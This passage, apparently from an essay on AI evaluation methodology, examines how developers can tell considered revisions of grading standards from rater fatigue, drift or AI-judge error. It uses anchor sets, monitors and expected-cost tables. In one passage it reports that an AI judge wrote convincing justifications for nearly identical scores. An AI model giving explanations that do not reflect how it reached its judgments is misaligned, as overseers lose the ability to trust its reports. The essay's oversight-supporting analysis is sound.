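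Ammann gives examples of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to convert its members. Finley starts with no opinion, but a recommender system keeps suggesting jazz videos until Finley becomes obsessed.

Ammann proposes judging a change by how far people determine it themselves, including whether they can slow, redirect or stop it. Daniel's change passes this test, Elsa's fails and Finley's falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to change, and the recommender may exploit compulsive habits. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point, not a complete theory.

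One objection to the test is that people sometimes choose to bind their future selves. Suppose a pill pays $1 million but makes whoever takes it 1% more like a murderer, and each pill makes the next one more acceptable. Someone who foresees this might take one pill and sign a contract not to take any more. Their later self may want to break the contract. Both the change and the contract were voluntary, so the test doesn't determine which self should prevail. Carroll and colleagues give an everyday version in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some.

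Another objection is that people can legitimately change their views about how to serve their most basic values, but not the values themselves. This fits some changes in grading standards. If a developer wants users to understand their tax returns, a move from brief to thorough answers reflects a view about what helps, which the developer can test by measuring how well users understand. The objection fits less well when people disagree about the aim itself, such as how much an assistant should comfort users and how much it should challenge them.

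A fair process also doesn't guarantee a good standard. A panel of raters could discuss a rubric freely and still adopt a worse one, and manipulation could happen to improve a rater's standard. A value revision, as defined here, requires good reasons as well as a fair process, and a fair process is only partial evidence that the reasons were good.

### When a metric prevents revision

Ammann's warning about blocked change applies to automatic judges. Once people express a value as a metric, they tend to pay less attention to anything the metric leaves out, so they notice fewer of the metric's flaws and have less chance to correct them. Ammann calls this value collapse, a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen.

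A developer who hands all grading to an AI judge may get a very stable standard because nobody is in a position to improve it. For example, a person who screens job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the company should be looking for something else. An AI system that applies the existing criteria will reject that candidate, and nobody will learn from the application. The EvalGen study suggests that this loss could be substantial, since five of nine participants discovered or changed criteria by reading outputs themselves.

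This is a reason to keep some people reading ordinary outputs even if the AI judge matches human labels well. It doesn't require following every change those people suggest.

### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that interaction with AI will change people's preferences and proposes limits on how much and how fast. It compares people's expected preferences under the actual system with those under a baseline, such as a human tutor in education. The total difference over time must stay within a budget B, and no single step may cause a shift larger than δ_max.

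Having both limits is useful. In the earlier chain of 100 recalibrations, each step moved the judge by only 0.005, so a step limit of 0.01 would have allowed a total shift of 0.5. A limit on the total would have stopped it sooner. But neither limit distinguishes good changes from bad ones, so an excellent tutor might exceed a limit while a small harmful change stays within both. They also apply only to changes the system causes, so they wouldn't catch raters who would have grown tired or careless under the baseline too.

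*Moral Change or Noise?* focuses on the choice of training method. A developer can give recent labels more weight if people's preferences have legitimately changed, but methods designed for noisy labels are more suitable if their answers are just inconsistent. Reweighting throws away useful old labels if the changes were noise, while treating a real change as noise leaves the system aligned with people's past preferences.

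The paper gives preference construction as one legitimate cause of gradual change. On this view, people form their preferences as they answer questions, and their later answers may be better considered than their earlier ones. This resembles criteria drift, but a trend in the answers doesn't establish that preference construction is happening. The paper therefore concludes that alignment requires understanding why preferences change.

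### What outside evidence can show

Labels alone may not distinguish revision from error, so the developer needs other evidence. Five kinds are fairly easy to collect, although each can mislead.

If a rater returns to the old standard after a night's sleep, that suggests the shift came from fatigue. If the new standard persists, it may be a considered revision, but it may also be slow drift or a habit learned from the system's outputs. A genuine revision can also look like fatigue if the rater forgets a recently adopted rule over the weekend.

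A rater who has revised a rule should apply it to earlier outputs too, as some EvalGen participants did when they changed their grades. The developer should mix old outputs with new ones and hide the original labels, because raters may otherwise repeat their old grades to stay consistent. Different grades don't show that the revision was justified, because a rater whose standard has permanently slipped will also grade the old outputs differently.

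To tell whether a rater has revised the rule or is just tired, the developer can ask the rater to mark every slip in an output before deciding whether to accept it. In the example with eight outputs, both kinds of rater accept output 5, but one who has revised the rule will mark the slip first, while a tired one will miss it.

Asking a rater to explain a changed standard doesn't work as well when the rater notices slips but has gradually stopped caring about them. That rater can probably also think of a reason afterwards. The new Mistral judge in Zhang and Yang's experiments wrote specific justifications for scores that were nearly all the same, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence about how a judge reached its score. It helps if the rater writes down the new rule first and the developer then checks whether that rule predicts the rater's labels on fresh items.

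Agreement among raters is stronger evidence that a new standard is an improvement when they adopt it independently. Suppose the standard has a 70% chance of being an improvement, and each rater is twice as likely to adopt it if it is an improvement as if it is an error. If five raters adopt it independently, the chance rises to about 99%. But if all five are reacting to the same feature of the same outputs, they provide only as much evidence as one rater, and the chance rises to only about 82%.

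People who haven't seen the outputs would judge more independently, but they would also lack the experience that may have justified the revision. A compromise is to show different groups outputs from different systems. If the groups separately arrive at the same new criterion, it is less likely to be an overreaction to one system's quirks, though the groups could still share a bias from their training or culture.

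The developer can ask whether people who hold the old standard accept the new one after hearing the reasons for it, and whether people who hold the new standard still accept it after reviewing the reasons for the old one. A change that both groups accept is a good candidate for a considered revision. This test is close to the idea behind ParetoUD and shares its drawback of rejecting worthwhile changes that people with the old standard can't yet appreciate. Daniel, for example, might not have endorsed a love of jazz before he acquired it, although he did endorse trying to acquire it.

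Comparing neighbouring versions can miss the total change, as with the chain of recalibrations. In the pill example, the person might approve of each step both before and after taking it, but the person who took the first pill would be horrified by the person who took the hundredth.

### Anchors that have gone out of date

A frozen anchor set registers every considered revision as error, because its labels still reflect the old standard.

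Suppose a developer has 200 anchors and decides that answers should include explanations. Under the new standard, 40 brief answers that people had scored at 0.9 deserve only 0.4. A judge that applies the new standard perfectly lowers those 40 scores by 0.5 each and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average score falls by 0.10. The average also falls by 0.10 if a judge becomes 0.10 stricter on every answer, so a monitor that tracks the average would raise the same alarm in both cases.

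The individual items tell them apart:

| | 40 brief answers | Other 160 answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that adopts the revision | −0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Judge that is stricter overall | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

It therefore helps to write down, before the new judge scores the anchors, which ones the revision should affect and which it shouldn't. This won't help if an error would change the scores in exactly the same way as the proposed revision. A judge that has developed an unjustified bias toward long answers may lower the same 40 scores, and the developer then needs evidence about whether explanations help users.

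Once the developer accepts a revision, people should relabel the affected anchors. A monitor like Li's also needs a new baseline.

If people relabel an anchor whenever the judge disagrees with it, the anchors will follow the judge and stop being a check on it. A safer rule is to relabel only for a reason that doesn't depend on the judge's scores, such as a new finding about what users understand or a documented policy decision. The old labels should stay on file next to the new ones, because many small updates could otherwise add up unnoticed.

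### Whether to follow the change

Even with all this evidence, the developer will usually have to decide without being certain. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a moved standard is a considered revision. Following an error does 3 units of harm, perhaps because the developer would have to retrain the system and correct bad advice it gave users. Refusing a genuine revision does 1 unit of harm, because users get somewhat worse answers for a while.

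| | Revision (70%) | Error (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the new standard | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Waiting is better here, even though the change is probably a revision. With these losses, the developer should follow the new standard only if the chance of a revision is above 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

The chance is close enough to this threshold for even a modest test to be useful. Suppose the developer gives the raters a rest first. If the change is an error, there is an 80% chance that they return to the old standard, compared with 10% if it is a revision. The developer follows the change if it persists and waits if it doesn't. The expected cost is then:

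0.3 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.25

The first term covers errors that persist after the rest period, and the second covers revisions that disappear after it. The test reduces the expected loss from 0.7 to 0.25, so it is worth doing if running it adds less than 0.45 to the loss.

But this assumes that most errors come from fatigue. If half of them come from slow drift that rest doesn't affect, only 40% of errors disappear, the expected loss rises to 0.61, and the test is worth only 0.09. The developer would then do better to gather evidence about slow drift, such as a comparison with the original labels.

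Waiting also does more harm over time if users keep receiving worse answers. Once the loss from refusing a revision rises above about 1.29, following the change has the lower expected loss, even at 70%. The developer can slow this rise by having raters label new items under both standards during the wait, so that the labels for retraining already exist if the change turns out to be a revision.
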